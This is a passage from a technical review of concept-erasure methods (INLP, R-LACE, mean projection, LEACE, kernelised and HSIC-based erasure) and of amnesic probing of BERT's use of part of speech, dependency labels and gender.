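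INLP evidently did the same. Its accuracy and divergence (7.77) are identical to those of the random control, and Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that all information was gone. When every vector is zero, the output layer gives the same scores at every position, so BERT always predicts the same word. The remaining accuracy of 4.67 percent is presumably how often that word is correct. In the re-run, Dobrzeniecka and colleagues obtained the same accuracy and divergence after deleting 900 random directions.

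For masked words, the experiment provides no evidence that BERT uses dependency labels, but it doesn't show that BERT ignores them either, because INLP could not remove them without removing everything else. The control with restored labels doesn't serve its purpose here, since its 20.46 percent probably reflects how well a newly trained output layer can guess a word from its dependency label alone. These results, together with the narrow margin for unmasked words, leave little support for Elazar and colleagues' conclusion that dependency information is important for word prediction.

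Removing coarse part of speech with INLP lowered accuracy by 23.7 points, compared with 2.4 for random deletion. INLP consistently did more damage than random deletion as the rounds went on. Restoring the label raised accuracy to 66.49 percent, above the original 56.98. The label is therefore a strong hint when the word is hidden, and could easily compensate for other losses.

Unlike with unmasked text, removing phrase boundaries lowered accuracy on masked text. Deleting phrase starts lowered it by 0.8 points and deleting phrase ends by 1.5, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for the random controls. The effects are small, but they suggest that BERT makes some use of phrase boundaries when predicting a missing word. Elazar and colleagues warn against comparing effect sizes between masked and unmasked text, because INLP deleted different numbers of directions in the two settings.

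### Function words suffer most

The average loss for coarse part of speech hides large differences between kinds of words. Elazar and colleagues broke down the masked results by the correct word's part of speech (accuracy in percent):

| Correct word | Before | After random deletion | After INLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunction | 78.01 | 72.94 | 4.28 |
| Determiner | 82.29 | 83.53 | 16.64 |
| Particle | 96.40 | 95.71 | 18.74 |
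| Adposition | 73.80 | 72.21 | 37.86 |
| Verb | 46.72 | 44.85 | 34.99 |
| Noun | 42.91 | 38.94 | 34.26 |
| Numeral | 40.32 | 40.19 | 33.41 |

After the removal, BERT often predicted content words where the sentence needed a function word. In the sentences that Elazar and colleagues inspected, "and" became "rotate", "of" became "say" and "a" became "final". They also ran an automatic part-of-speech tagger over the predictions for 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks. The number of predictions tagged as nouns or verbs rose from 200 before the removal to 3,982 after it.

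A model that has lost part-of-speech information would be expected to make these errors, and random damage would be unlikely to produce them so consistently. The difference between word classes also makes sense, because English has only a few determiners, so part of speech almost settles the choice when a gap needs one. When a gap needs a noun, there are still thousands of candidates, and BERT has to choose among them by meaning, which INLP was not supposed to remove. The loss for nouns can therefore be small even if BERT uses the information that a word is a noun.

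In a related experiment, Elazar and colleagues removed one distinction at a time, such as determiner versus everything else, running INLP for 60 rounds each time to make the results comparable. Removing the determiner distinction lowered accuracy over all words from 56.98 to 51.04 percent, and removing the punctuation distinction lowered it to 53.12. Removing the noun distinction lowered it only to 55.79, just below the random controls, which scored between 56.05 and 56.49. Accuracy on particles had fallen sharply in the breakdown, but removing the particle distinction lowered accuracy over all words by only 1.7 points, probably because particles make up a small share of them.

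### Removing a property from an earlier layer

The experiments so far applied INLP to the last layer, so no later layers could compensate for the removal. Elazar and colleagues also applied it at each earlier layer and let the remaining layers run. They tested the four properties that INLP could remove without deleting too many dimensions, which excluded dependency labels and fine-grained part of speech. At each layer they used a projection learned from that layer's vectors, and they left the markers at the start and end of the text unchanged.

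They first measured recoverability, the extent to which a property removed at one layer reappears in later layers, by training new probes on all the later layers. In unmasked text, coarse part of speech largely came back. When it was removed from any of the first seven layers, probes on later layers scored only 5.7 to 12.7 points below their usual accuracy. When it was removed from the higher layers, the gap was 16.6 to 46.4 points.

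This is not surprising, since the later, nonlinear layers may recover a word's part of speech if enough of its identity survives. In some cases the later probes were even more accurate than usual. Elazar and colleagues also stress that INLP removes only an approximation of the property. Unchanged predictions after an early removal are therefore hard to interpret, because BERT may not need the property or may have restored it before making the prediction.

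Masked text showed the opposite pattern. Coarse part of speech was harder to recover after removal from the lower layers than from the upper ones. When INLP removed it from the second layer, probes on the later layers scored 32.7 to 42.1 percent, close to the 31.8 percent from always guessing the most common label. The other properties showed no consistent trend, and Elazar and colleagues left open what the patterns mean.

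They then compared each removal's effect on word prediction at the output with the effect of deleting random directions at the same layer. In unmasked text, removing coarse part of speech or named entities hurt word prediction most at layer 11, lowering it by 41 and 31 points respectively. At some layers, removing a property improved word prediction.

In masked text, coarse part of speech mattered most at layer 3 and its neighbours, along with layer 12, and named entities mattered most at layer 4. Phrase starts mattered most at layers 5 and 7, although the loss was small, and phrase ends at layer 6, which fits the suggestion that BERT uses phrase boundaries before the last layer. The layer 3 result is puzzling because probes could read part of speech accurately from masked positions only towards the end of the network. INLP may have deleted something at layer 3 that correlates with part of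 speech and that BERT relies on for other reasons.

### Do BERT's layers follow the classical order?

Elazar and colleagues compared these results with a well-known claim about BERT. Older language-processing systems worked in stages, first identifying parts of speech, then sentence structure, then meaning. In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) reported that BERT's layers follow much the same order: parts of speech, parsing, named entities, semantic roles (who did what to whom), and finally coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing).

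One of their two measures was the weight that a probe gave to each layer when it could draw on all of them. The other was the expected layer. To calculate it, they trained a series of probes, each with access to one more layer than the last, and recorded how much each added layer l improved the score:

Δ(l) = Score(l) − Score(l − 1)

E = Σ_l l · Δ(l) / Σ_l Δ(l)

If layer 2 added 6 points, layer 4 added 2 and no other layer added anything, the expected layer would be (2 × 6 + 4 × 2) / 8 = 2.5. A low value means the lower layers contain most of the information the probe uses. Tenney and colleagues cautioned that observing a pattern with a probe does not show how the model uses that pattern.

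The amnesic results for unmasked text agree with this order on named entities, which mattered more in the upper layers. They seem to disagree on part of speech. Tenney and colleagues placed it in the lower layers, but Elazar and colleagues found that removing it did the most damage at layer 11. The comparison is imperfect because the order came from BERT-large and the amnesic results from BERT-base.

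The disagreement may also be smaller than it looks. Suppose BERT computes a word's part of speech in layer 2 and carries it to the output. A probe will find it early, but removing it early will do little harm if later layers can restore it, as the recoverability results suggest they can. Removing it at layer 11 leaves only one layer to restore it. It is therefore safer to conclude that amnesic probing shows where removing a property most harms word prediction, which need not be where BERT computes the property. Elazar and colleagues make the stronger claim that their method reveals which layers are responsible for processing it.

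Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021) challenged the expected layer more directly. In *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, they reproduced the original findings but argued that these partly reflect the length of the text involved in each task. Linking two distant words tends to require higher layers than linking neighbours, whatever the task. When they compared examples of similar length, dependency labelling always had a lower expected layer than named-entity recognition, but the order reversed when they compared dependencies spanning at least nine tokens with names spanning three to five.

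Slobodkin and colleagues could obtain 196 different rankings of seven tasks in BERT-base by varying the mix of lengths in each task. An exact order based on one dataset is therefore unreliable, but the layers still constrain the order considerably, since seven tasks have 5,040 possible rankings. Part of speech was not among the seven tasks, so this finding does not settle the disagreement with the amnesic results.

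Other studies support a rough version of the order. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) found it in a Dutch BERT and a multilingual one, although information about part of speech was spread over more layers than the peak in probe accuracy suggested. In *Probe-Less Probing of BERT's Layer-Wise Linguistic Knowledge with Masked Word Prediction*, Aoyama and Schneider (2022) examined which words BERT would predict at each layer instead of using probes. They found a similar order, but the layers at which syntactic and semantic information appeared varied with the kind of word.

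The question is still open for newer models. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (Acevedo, Laio and Baroni, 2026) describes an emerging consensus that models process syntax before semantics, and its geometric tests partly confirm this. *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets* (2026) reports a geometric pattern that separates function words from other words in the early layers of BERT, GPT-2 and several recent models. The pattern fades in deeper layers.

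Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026), in *The Grammar of Transformers*, reviewed 337 studies of syntax in transformers. Probing studies most often found that syntactic information was strongest in the middle layers, though usually not confined to them. Graichen and colleagues favour the view that the layers transform information gradually and with overlap, rather than in a strict sequence of stages. Only 19 percent of the 337 studies intervened in a model, so most of the evidence concerns where information can be read, not where the model uses it.

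## Removing what a linear classifier can use, and as little else as possible

The amnesic results depend on INLP. In masked text, INLP deleted 240 directions to remove coarse part of speech and the whole space to remove dependency labels. Three newer methods need far fewer directions. R-LACE finds them by optimisation, mean projection computes them from class averages, and LEACE computes the smallest change to the vectors that achieves linear guardedness. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues used mean projection and LEACE to test which of the original findings hold without INLP.

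### The exact meaning of linear guardedness

So far, linear guardedness has meant that no linear classifier predicts Z better than a constant guess. The exact definition depends on what counts as better. Let x be the representation of a randomly chosen token and z its label, written as a list with a 1 for the token's class and a 0 for every other class. A linear predictor computes one score per class, Θx + b, and a loss L measures how badly the scores fit the label. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, consider every non-negative loss that is convex in the scores. By their definition, the vectors linearly guard the property if, for each such loss,

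inf_{Θ,b} E[L(Θx + b, z)] = inf_b E[L(b, z)]

Here E is the average over the data, and inf is the lowest value that a predictor can reach or approach. The predictor on the left can use x and the one on the right cannot, so the equation means that x does not help. Logistic regression and support vector machines both train with convex losses, so neither can do better with guarded vectors than without them.

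An earlier definition, which Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022) gave in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, allows for degrees:

I_V(x → z) = H_V(z) − H_V(z | x)

H_V(z | x) is the lowest cross-entropy loss that a family V of classifiers can reach when predicting z from the vectors x, and H_V(z) is the lowest it can reach without them. The vectors are ε-guarded if the difference between the two losses is smaller than ε.

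A guarded property may still be partly predictable, because accuracy is not a convex loss. Suppose nine in ten singular words lie at 1 on some line and the tenth lies at −9, while nine in ten plural words lie at −1 and the tenth at 9. Both classes average 0, which is enough for linear guardedness, as shown below. Yet the rule "singular if above zero" is right 90 percent of the time. Training with a convex loss does not find this rule, because its rare errors are so large. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes a similar point about AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a random member of one class above a random member of the other. The AUROC in this example is 0.81, compared with 0.5 for a useless score.

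Guardedness also applies only to classifiers that predict the property directly. Ravfogel and colleagues describe points in four clusters, one in each quadrant of a plane. If singular words occupy two opposite quadrants and plural words the other two, a linear classifier cannot separate them. But a classifier with four labels can give each quadrant its own label, which is enough to identify a word as singular or plural. BERT's output layer chooses among 30,000 words, so even removal at the last layer does not guarantee that the predicted word is independent of the property.

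### R-LACE: training a projection against a classifier

In R-LACE, the method of Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, training adjusts a classifier's weights θ to lower the prediction loss and a projection P to raise it:

min_θ max_{P ∈ 𝒫_k} Σ_n ℓ(z_n, θᵀP x_n)

The set 𝒫_k contains all orthogonal projections that delete k dimensions. The researcher chooses k in advance, ideally the smallest number that works. INLP trains each classifier before it projects, so the classifier and the projection are not optimized against each other.

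For linear regression, the problem has an exact solution. If the rows of a matrix X are the centred vectors and z is the list of their labels, deleting one direction is enough: Xᵀz, the covariance between vectors and labels. INLP's first round instead deletes the direction of the best regression weights, (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀz. The two directions usually differ, as in the example of Jin and colleagues.

For logistic regression, Ravfogel and colleagues found no such formula, so R-LACE searches numerically. One obstacle is that the average of two projections is usually not a projection. In a plane, for example, averaging the projection that deletes the first coordinate with the one that deletes the second gives a matrix that halves both. R-LACE therefore searches the larger set of all such averages, called the Fantope. For vectors with d dimensions, it consists of the symmetric matrices whose eigenvalues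 lie between 0 and 1 and add up to d − k. The search has four steps, of which it repeats the first three:

1. Keep P fixed and change θ slightly to lower the loss.
2. Keep θ fixed and change P slightly to raise the loss.
3. Move P to the nearest matrix in the Fantope.
4. At the end, replace P with a true projection that keeps its d − k leading eigenvectors.

Alternating steps of this kind may fail to reach the best solution, but they worked well on BERT. The main test was the biography task from *Null It Out*, with the [CLS] vectors of a BERT model that had no further training. A constant guess gets 53.5 percent on gender:

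| Vectors | Gender accuracy | Occupation accuracy | Typical gap | Correlation of gap with share of women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 99.32% | 79.14% | 0.145 | 0.813 |
| R-LACE, 1 direction | 52.48% | 78.86% | 0.109 | 0.680 |
| R-LACE, 100 directions | 52.77% | 77.28% | 0.102 | 0.615 |
| INLP, 1 direction | 98.98% | 79.09% | 0.137 | 0.816 |
| INLP, 100 directions | 53.21% | 71.94% | 0.099 | 0.604 |

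R-LACE removed gender information by deleting one direction, while INLP needed to delete about a hundred. Occupation accuracy fell by 0.3 points with R-LACE and by 7.2 with INLP. This is strong evidence that most of INLP's deletions were unnecessary for removing gender.

The typical gap, however, fell by only a quarter when gender became undetectable. In a BERT model fine-tuned to predict occupations, deleting one direction lowered the accuracy of predicting gender from 96.9 to 54.6 percent, but the gap only from 0.123 to 0.117. The gap probably shrank so little because it compares men and women within an occupation, while R-LACE removes the overall difference between them. In the original INLP experiment, each classifier was trained on data from a single occupation.

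### Mean projection

Haghighatkhah and colleagues introduced mean projection, a single-step alternative to INLP that doesn't have to search for directions. For a property with two values, it removes each vector's component along the difference between the class averages, w = μ₁ − μ₀, using the same formula as one round of INLP, so both classes end up with the same average. A property with k values requires removing k − 1 directions. On GloVe vectors of masculine, feminine and neutral words, removing two directions reduced a linear classifier's accuracy to about 34 percent, compared with 33 percent for guessing. INLP took 12 rounds to reach that level.

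Averages are sensitive to outliers. In the example with words at 9 and −9, both averages are already 0, so mean projection would change nothing and the simple rule would stay 90 percent accurate. Haghighatkhah and colleagues therefore proposed a second method based on the Tukey median. The depth of a point is the smallest number of data points on one side of any boundary through it, and the Tukey median is a point of maximum depth. Deleting the direction between the two classes' medians guarantees a minimum number of errors for every linear classifier. Finding these medians takes too much computation in hundreds of dimensions, so they recommend mean projection in practice.

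### Equal averages are necessary and sufficient

Belrose and colleagues proved that vectors linearly guard a property exactly when all its classes have the same average vector. The proof that equal averages are sufficient relies on the loss being convex. By Jensen's inequality, a predictor's average loss over a class is at least the loss at its average score for that class. A linear predictor's average score depends only on the class's average vector, so if every class has the same average μ, the predictor does no better than the constant guess Θμ + b.

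For the other half, suppose that logistic regression cannot improve on the constant guess that gives each class i its frequency p_i. Then the gradient of the loss must be zero when all weights are zero. For class i the gradient is

E[(p_i − z_i) x] = p_i (E[x] − E[x | class i])

and it vanishes only if the class average equals the overall average. Apart from its sign, the right-hand side is also the covariance between x and z_i. Linear guardedness therefore holds exactly when the matrix of these covariances, Σ_xz, is zero.

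The theorem gives a test for any removal method of the form r(x) = Ax + b. The method turns Σ_xz into AΣ_xz, so it achieves guardedness if and only if AΣ_xz = 0. Mean projection passes this test, although its inventors had not proved this. Many other choices of A also pass, including the zero matrix, which maps every vector to the same point, so the remaining problem is to find the method that changes the vectors least.

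An orthogonal projection moves each vector to the nearest point in the space that remains, but it is not always the smallest change that removes the property. The theorem fixes only the directions to delete, not where the vectors should end up. Belrose and colleagues give an example in which each vector's first number is random noise, 1 or −1, and its second number is that noise plus the property, which is also 1 or −1. Setting the second number to zero, as an orthogonal projection would, removes the property with a mean squared change of 2. Replacing it with a copy of the first number also removes the property, but the mean squared change is only 1, because the second number keeps its noise.

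### LEACE

LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, computes the best such replacement directly:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − E[x])

The formula has four steps:

1. Subtract the overall average E[x].
2. Multiply by the whitening matrix W, the inverse square root of the covariance matrix Σ_xx. This rescales the data so that every direction has a variance of 1 and no two directions correlate.
3. Apply P, the orthogonal projection onto the span of WΣ_xz, to pick out the part that correlates with the property. (In INLP and R-LACE, P stood for the projection that keeps the rest.)
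4. Return that part to the original scale with W⁺, the pseudoinverse of W, and subtract it from x.

Belrose and colleagues proved that no other map of the form Ax + b achieves guardedness with a smaller mean squared change. The result holds for the Euclidean norm and for any other norm that comes from an inner product.

For a worked example, take vectors of two numbers with zero mean, Σ_xx = diag(4, 1) and Σ_xz = (0.4, 0.2), where z is 1 for singular and 0 for plural. If the classes are equally common, their averages are (0.8, 0.4) and (−0.8, −0.4). Whitening halves the first number and keeps the second:

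W = diag(0.5, 1), WΣ_xz = (0.2, 0.2)

P = [ 0.5 0.5 ; 0.5 0.5 ], W⁺PW = [ 0.5 1 ; 0.25 0.5 ]

r(x) = (0.5x₁ − x₂, −0.25x₁ + 0.5x₂)

The vector (2, 1), which points along the difference between the averages, becomes (0, 0). Mean projection also sends it to zero. The two methods differ on other vectors: LEACE leaves (2, −1) where it is, while mean projection moves it to (0.8, −1.6). Their mean squared changes are

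LEACE: E[(0.5x₁ + x₂)²] + E[(0.25x₁ + 0.5x₂)²] = 2 + 0.5 = 2.5

Orthogonal projection: E[(2x₁ + x₂)²] / 5 = 17 / 5 = 3.4

Mean projection and LEACE both subtract a multiple of (2, 1) and differ only in how they choose the multiple. Mean projection uses 2x₁ + x₂, which depends mostly on the first number, even though that number is large for reasons unrelated to the property. LEACE uses x₁ + 2x₂, the best linear predictor of the property. So for a property with two values, LEACE measures along a probe's direction, as INLP does, but subtracts along the difference between the averages, as mean projection does.

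If the researcher knows every vector's label, an even smaller change is enough. Oracle LEACE, as Belrose and colleagues call this version, shifts each class's vectors so that their average equals the overall average. In the example, this gives a mean squared change of 0.8. Ordinary LEACE needs labels only to compute its matrices and can then change vectors whose labels are unknown.

A practical drawback of LEACE is that it can lengthen a vector, which an orthogonal projection never does. In the example, (0, 1) becomes (−1, 0.5), which is about 12 percent longer. When Belrose and colleagues applied LEACE to layer after layer of some models, this growth made the computation fail, and they had to mix in some of the orthogonal projection.

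### LEACE on BERT

On the biography vectors, LEACE reduced gender accuracy to chance by removing a single direction. It was about a hundred times faster than R-LACE, which came close to chance but did not reach it. Occupation accuracy fell from 79.3 to 77.3 percent, and the typical gap from 0.198 to 0.084. When Belrose and colleagues refitted the occupation classifier to the changed vectors, accuracy rose to 78.1 percent and the gap to 0.158. As with R-LACE, the vectors of men and women within an occupation can still differ on average. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* addresses this by imposing its constraint separately within each class of the task.

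Belrose and colleagues also reran part of the amnesic experiments on BERT-base with unmasked text. They removed 18 part-of-speech labels from one layer at a time and let the remaining layers run. LEACE removed 17 dimensions. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360, and a probe still scored above the majority rate. LEACE had little effect on word prediction up to layer 8 and its largest effect at layer 11, while INLP had its largest effect at layer 6.

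The LEACE result matches Elazar and colleagues' finding that removing coarse part of speech from unmasked text hurts most at layer 11. Belrose and colleagues conclude that the causal effect of part of speech is concentrated there. In both studies, though, removing the property early may do little harm because later layers restore it.

To prevent such recovery, Belrose and colleagues devised concept scrubbing, which removes the property from every layer in turn and fits each LEACE map to vectors that have already passed through the earlier maps. They tested it only on left-to-right models. In the smallest LLaMA model, removing part of speech with LEACE, which is an oblique projection, raised the prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. An orthogonal projection that achieves the same guardedness raised it to 3.24, and it did more damage than LEACE in all seven models. Random deletions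 left the loss at 0.69. An orthogonal projection can therefore make a model seem to rely on a property considerably more than it does, even when it deletes only the necessary directions.

### The amnesic experiments with three erasers

Dobrzeniecka and colleagues repeated the last-layer experiments on BERT-base with INLP, mean projection and LEACE. They covered dependency labels and both kinds of part of speech, because the data for named entities and phrase boundaries were no longer available. For masked words the results were as follows (accuracies in percent):

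| | Dependency label | Fine part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions deleted by INLP | 738 | 900 | 240 |
| Directions deleted by mean projection or LEACE | 41 | 45 | 12 |
| Word accuracy before | 56.98 | 56.98 | 56.98 |
| After INLP | 16.96 | 13.94 | 33.29 |
| Random control for INLP | 9.24 | 4.67 | 54.29 |
| After mean projection | 44.61 | 34.20 | 48.56 |
| Random control for mean projection | 56.70 | 56.69 | 56.87 |
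| After LEACE | 48.20 | 37.60 | 50.44 |
| Random control for LEACE | 56.54 | 56.58 | 56.74 |
| INLP, label restored | 61.95 | 63.97 | 64.63 |
| Mean projection, label restored | 64.72 | 66.95 | 65.09 |
| LEACE, label restored | 64.41 | 66.80 | 64.78 |

The counts of 41, 45 and 12 correspond to one direction per label, but at most 40, 44 and 11 of these directions are independent, because the class averages together determine the overall average.

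With INLP, the random control did more damage than the real removal for two of the three properties, so those experiments provide no evidence that BERT uses either property. But the comparison is somewhat unfair to INLP, because its 738 and 900 directions overlapped so much that removing them lowered the rank of the test vectors (the number of independent dimensions) by only 425 and 440. The same number of random directions would hardly overlap until they had used up the whole space, so the control deleted far more than INLP did. The rank figures are also rough. For one experiment on unmasked text, the paper reports that mean projection raised the rank by 17. A projection cannot raise rank, so the increase presumably reflects the numerical threshold used in counting.

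Mean projection and LEACE avoid this problem because they delete so little. Their random controls lost less than half a point, while the real removals lost between 6.5 and 22.8 points. The pattern was the same on unmasked text, where LEACE lowered word prediction accuracy from 94.12 percent to 86.82 when it removed dependency labels, 70.96 for fine part of speech and 90.18 for coarse part of speech. Its random controls all stayed above 93.7.

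Deleting random directions is still a lenient control, especially when so few are deleted. A stricter test would apply LEACE to the random word labels that Elazar and colleagues tried with INLP.

The methods differ less clearly in the control with restored labels. All nine accuracies are above the original 56.98 percent, and for coarse part of speech the three methods are within half a point of one another. The difference is larger in unmasked text, where accuracy with dependency labels restored was 87.1 percent after INLP but more than 96.5 percent after each of the other two methods. INLP had evidently deleted information there that the label could not replace.

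The removal was not quite complete. On unmasked text, new probes for dependency labels scored 14.3 percent after either mean projection or LEACE, compared with 11.4 percent for always guessing the most common label. For fine part of speech, they scored 16 to 17 percent, compared with 13.2 percent for guessing. The theorem applies only to the data used to compute the averages, and the averages of other sentences will differ slightly.

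LEACE reduced accuracy less than mean projection did in all six comparisons. Since both methods equalise the class averages and LEACE changes the vectors less, the difference of 2 to 4 points in masked text is probably unintended damage from mean projection. Part of that damage may occur because mean projection can shift the overall average, which LEACE preserves. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues nevertheless recommend starting with mean projection because it is simpler to compute, and switching to LEACE if the controls reveal a problem. The results in the table are some reason to prefer LEACE whenever the size of an effect matters.

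### Which of the original conclusions hold

The conclusion that BERT uses coarse part of speech to predict masked words holds, but the effect is much smaller than it first appeared. INLP lowered accuracy by 23.7 points in both the original experiment and the re-run, while LEACE lowered it by 6.5 points and mean projection by 8.4. Most of the original loss therefore came from deletions that were not needed to stop a linear classifier from detecting part of speech. Some of those deletions may have removed traces of part of speech that only a nonlinear classifier could use, but the last layer feeds into a simple output layer, so this is unlikely to explain most of the difference.

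The case for fine part of speech is now stronger. The re-run did not reproduce the original gap between INLP and random deletion, but mean projection and LEACE, which are better tests, support the same conclusion, with losses of 22.8 and 19.4 points in masked text.

For dependency labels, the original masked experiment was uninformative. The new losses of 12.4 points with mean projection and 8.8 with LEACE are evidence that masked word prediction uses information that a linear probe can use to identify these labels. It is less certain that this information is syntactic. A word with the label for determiners, for example, is nearly always a determiner, so removing dependency labels also removes much of the information about part of speech. The experiments did not remove one while holding the other constant.

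The new losses still do not rank the three properties by importance, because they increase with the number of labels, and a property with more labels can carry more information about the word.

The finding that accuracy falls most on function words holds only in part. Removing coarse part of speech with either newer method cut accuracy on determiners from 88 percent to 21, and on conjunctions from 80 percent to 0 with mean projection and 20 with LEACE. Accuracy on verbs did not change. But accuracy on particles, which had dropped from 96 to 19 percent in the original experiment, did not change either, and accuracy on adpositions did not fall. The samples seem to have been tiny, since the percentages are compatible with as few as 34 determiners and nine particles.

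Dobrzeniecka and colleagues argue that testing the other three properties would have added little because INLP had not given clear results for them. This is reasonable for phrase boundaries, whose removal had hardly any effect, but less convincing for named entities, whose removal had done far more damage than random deletion. The named-entity result still depends on INLP alone. The puzzling effect of removing part of speech at layer 3 in masked text also depends on INLP alone, because Belrose and colleagues tested the layers only with unmasked words.

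## Information that survives linear removal

LEACE and mean projection give all classes the same average vector, so no linear classifier trained with a convex loss can do better than a constant prediction. The classes can still differ in other ways, and BERT's later layers might use those differences because they are nonlinear.

### Four points with equal averages

If each cluster in the earlier four-quadrant example is shrunk to a point, singular words lie at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and plural words at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), with all four points equally common. This is an XOR ("exclusive or") arrangement, in which a word is plural exactly when its two coordinates have different signs. Both classes average (0, 0), so by the theorem in *LEACE* the vectors already guard number linearly. Logistic regression gives every point a 50 percent probability of being plural, and LEACE would leave all four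 points unchanged. A straight boundary that separates one point from the other three could classify three of the four correctly, but training with a convex loss does not find it.

A nonlinear classifier only has to multiply the two numbers. The product is 1 for singular words and −1 for plural ones. A probe with two hidden units can do the job as well, by computing

max(0, x₁ + x₂) + max(0, −x₁ − x₂)

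which is 2 for singular words and 0 for plural ones.

Real vectors also keep nonlinear information about a removed property, as the GloVe vectors did after INLP. Shao, Ziser and Cohen (2022), in *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter*, report a similar limit for spectral removal, which deletes the directions that covary most strongly with the labels. Deleting two directions from GloVe vectors lowered a linear classifier's accuracy on gender from 100 to 50.2 percent, but nonlinear information about gender remained.

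### Kernelised erasure

One way to treat a nonlinear classifier is as a linear classifier with extra features. In the XOR example, adding the product x₁x₂ as a third number makes the classes linearly separable, and a linear method could then delete it. A kernel is a function κ(x, y) that equals the dot product of two such extended vectors, Φ(x) and Φ(y), without listing their features. For vectors of two numbers, the kernel (xᵀy + 1)² corresponds to six features:

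Φ(x) = (1, √2x₁, √2x₂, x₁², x₂², √2x₁x₂)

The Gaussian kernel, exp(−γ‖x − y‖²), corresponds to infinitely many.

Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022), in *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, ran the R-LACE game on the features instead of the original vectors:

min_θ max_P Σ_n ℓ(z_n, θᵀPΦ(x_n))

The projection P deletes one direction of the feature space. An exact solution takes time proportional to the fourth power of the number of examples, so each Φ(x) was approximated by 1,024 numbers.

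This yields edited features, which a language model cannot process. They therefore trained a network f to turn each original vector into an edited vector of the same size, by minimising

‖PΦ(x) − Φ(f(x))‖² + ‖(I − P)Φ(f(x))‖²

The first term pushes the new vector's features to match the edited ones, and the second penalises anything left along the deleted direction. An exact match may be impossible. In the XOR example, deleting the product sets it to 0 and leaves both squares at 1, but two numbers whose squares are 1 have a product of 1 or −1.

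They tested the method on gender in GloVe vectors, which every type of classifier could initially predict with more than 99 percent accuracy. Afterwards, accuracy depended heavily on the classifier (in percent, where guessing gives about 50):

| Kernel used for removal | Classifier with the same kernel and settings | Laplace-kernel classifier with fixed settings | Network with one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
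| Linear | 54 | 93 | 97 |
| Polynomial | 59 | 93 | 97 |
| Gaussian | 69 | 93 | 97 |
| Laplace | 75 | 94 | 97 |
| Sigmoid | 49 | 89 | 97 |
| Equal mixture | 49 | 94 | 97 |

Removal worked fairly well against the kernel it was designed for, although the results for the polynomial and Gaussian kernels varied widely with the settings. It gave little protection against other nonlinear classifiers. Even after polynomial removal, a polynomial classifier with different settings recovered gender with 98 percent accuracy. The nonlinear kernels gave no more protection against the neural network than the linear one did.

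Ravfogel and colleagues hypothesised that a single feature space would contain all the information about gender, but concluded that the results contradict this. Changing the kernel or its settings changes the features, so deleting a direction from one set of features does not necessarily affect another set.

The experiments on BERT measured only the side effects of removing gender. Removal with the Gaussian kernel lowered accuracy at predicting occupations from 76.9 to 74.2 percent. The figures for gender recovery all come from GloVe.

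### Leakage through a linear output layer

The papers on INLP and amnesic probing relied on the argument that intervening at BERT's last layer avoids the problem, because the output layer computes each word's score linearly. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel et al.) proves a version of this argument for classifiers with two labels and shows that it fails for classifiers with more than two.

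When a linear classifier labels guarded vectors as positive or negative in sentiment, anyone trying to infer gender from the label alone can do little more than guess one gender for "positive" and the other for "negative". This combined rule is itself a linear boundary between vectors, so if it worked, a linear classifier could have predicted gender directly. The proof assumes that no such boundary is informative, which is stricter than guardedness against convex losses. The XOR points meet only the weaker condition. A classifier that cuts off the corner (1, 1) gives one label only to singular words, so its output carries some information about number.

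The result also has a version for accuracy. If the two genders are equally common and no linear classifier beats guessing by more than 2 percentage points, the share of men who receive a given label differs from the share of women who do by at most 4 points.

With four labels, the guarantee no longer holds, because each of the four points can have its own label. If the labels have the weights (1, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, −1), all multiplied by a large number α, the point (1, 1) gets the scores 2α, 0, −2α and 0, so the classifier chooses the first label with near certainty. This is possible because choosing the highest score is not a linear operation, even though the scores themselves are linear in the vector.

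Ravfogel and colleagues tested both cases on the biographies, using R-LACE to remove gender from BERT's [CLS] vectors. Classifiers trained to tell two occupations apart leaked little about gender. The researchers then trained classifiers with up to 64 labels to make the labels reveal gender, and four to eight labels were enough to recover it almost completely. Those labels did not stand for occupations, so the experiment does not show that an ordinary classifier leaks this much.

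Although BERT's output layer was trained to predict words rather than to recover a deleted property, it may still use some of the information about that property that LEACE leaves behind. If so, the 6.5-point drop in masked word prediction accuracy when LEACE removed coarse part of speech would understate how much BERT relies on that property.

### Nonlinear erasure on BERT's vectors

Newer methods try to make the vectors statistically independent of the property, which would defeat every classifier. They need a measure of dependence that also detects nonlinear patterns. Linear guardedness holds when every covariance between the vector and the labels is zero. The Hilbert–Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC) applies the same idea to kernel features of both:

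HSIC(x, z) = ‖Cov(Φ(x), Ψ(z))‖²

The double bars here mean the sum of all squared covariances. With a Gaussian kernel, for example, HSIC is zero only if x and z are independent.

Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, trained a small network to produce new vectors that have low HSIC (a measure of statistical dependence) with the unwanted property and high HSIC with the original vectors. A supervised version also keeps HSIC high with the labels of a task the vectors should still support. After each round of training, Obliviator selects functions of the new vectors that correlate with the information to be kept but not with the property, and uses them as input to the next round. Unlike kernelised erasure, which deletes a direction from the features of the original vectors, Obliviator penalises any trace of the property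 in the features of the new ones.

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, use a simpler objective. An encoder e turns x into a code u of 512 numbers, and a decoder d must reconstruct x from the code and the property's label z:

L = ‖x − d(u, z)‖² + λ · HSIC(u, z), where u = e(x)

The decoder receives the property separately, so the code does not need to contain it, but losing any other information makes the reconstruction worse. Simai and colleagues prove that if the reconstruction were perfect and the code exactly independent of the property, the code would keep all the other information. The proof assumes that this other information is independent of the property, and it does not guarantee that training achieves perfect reconstruction or exact independence.

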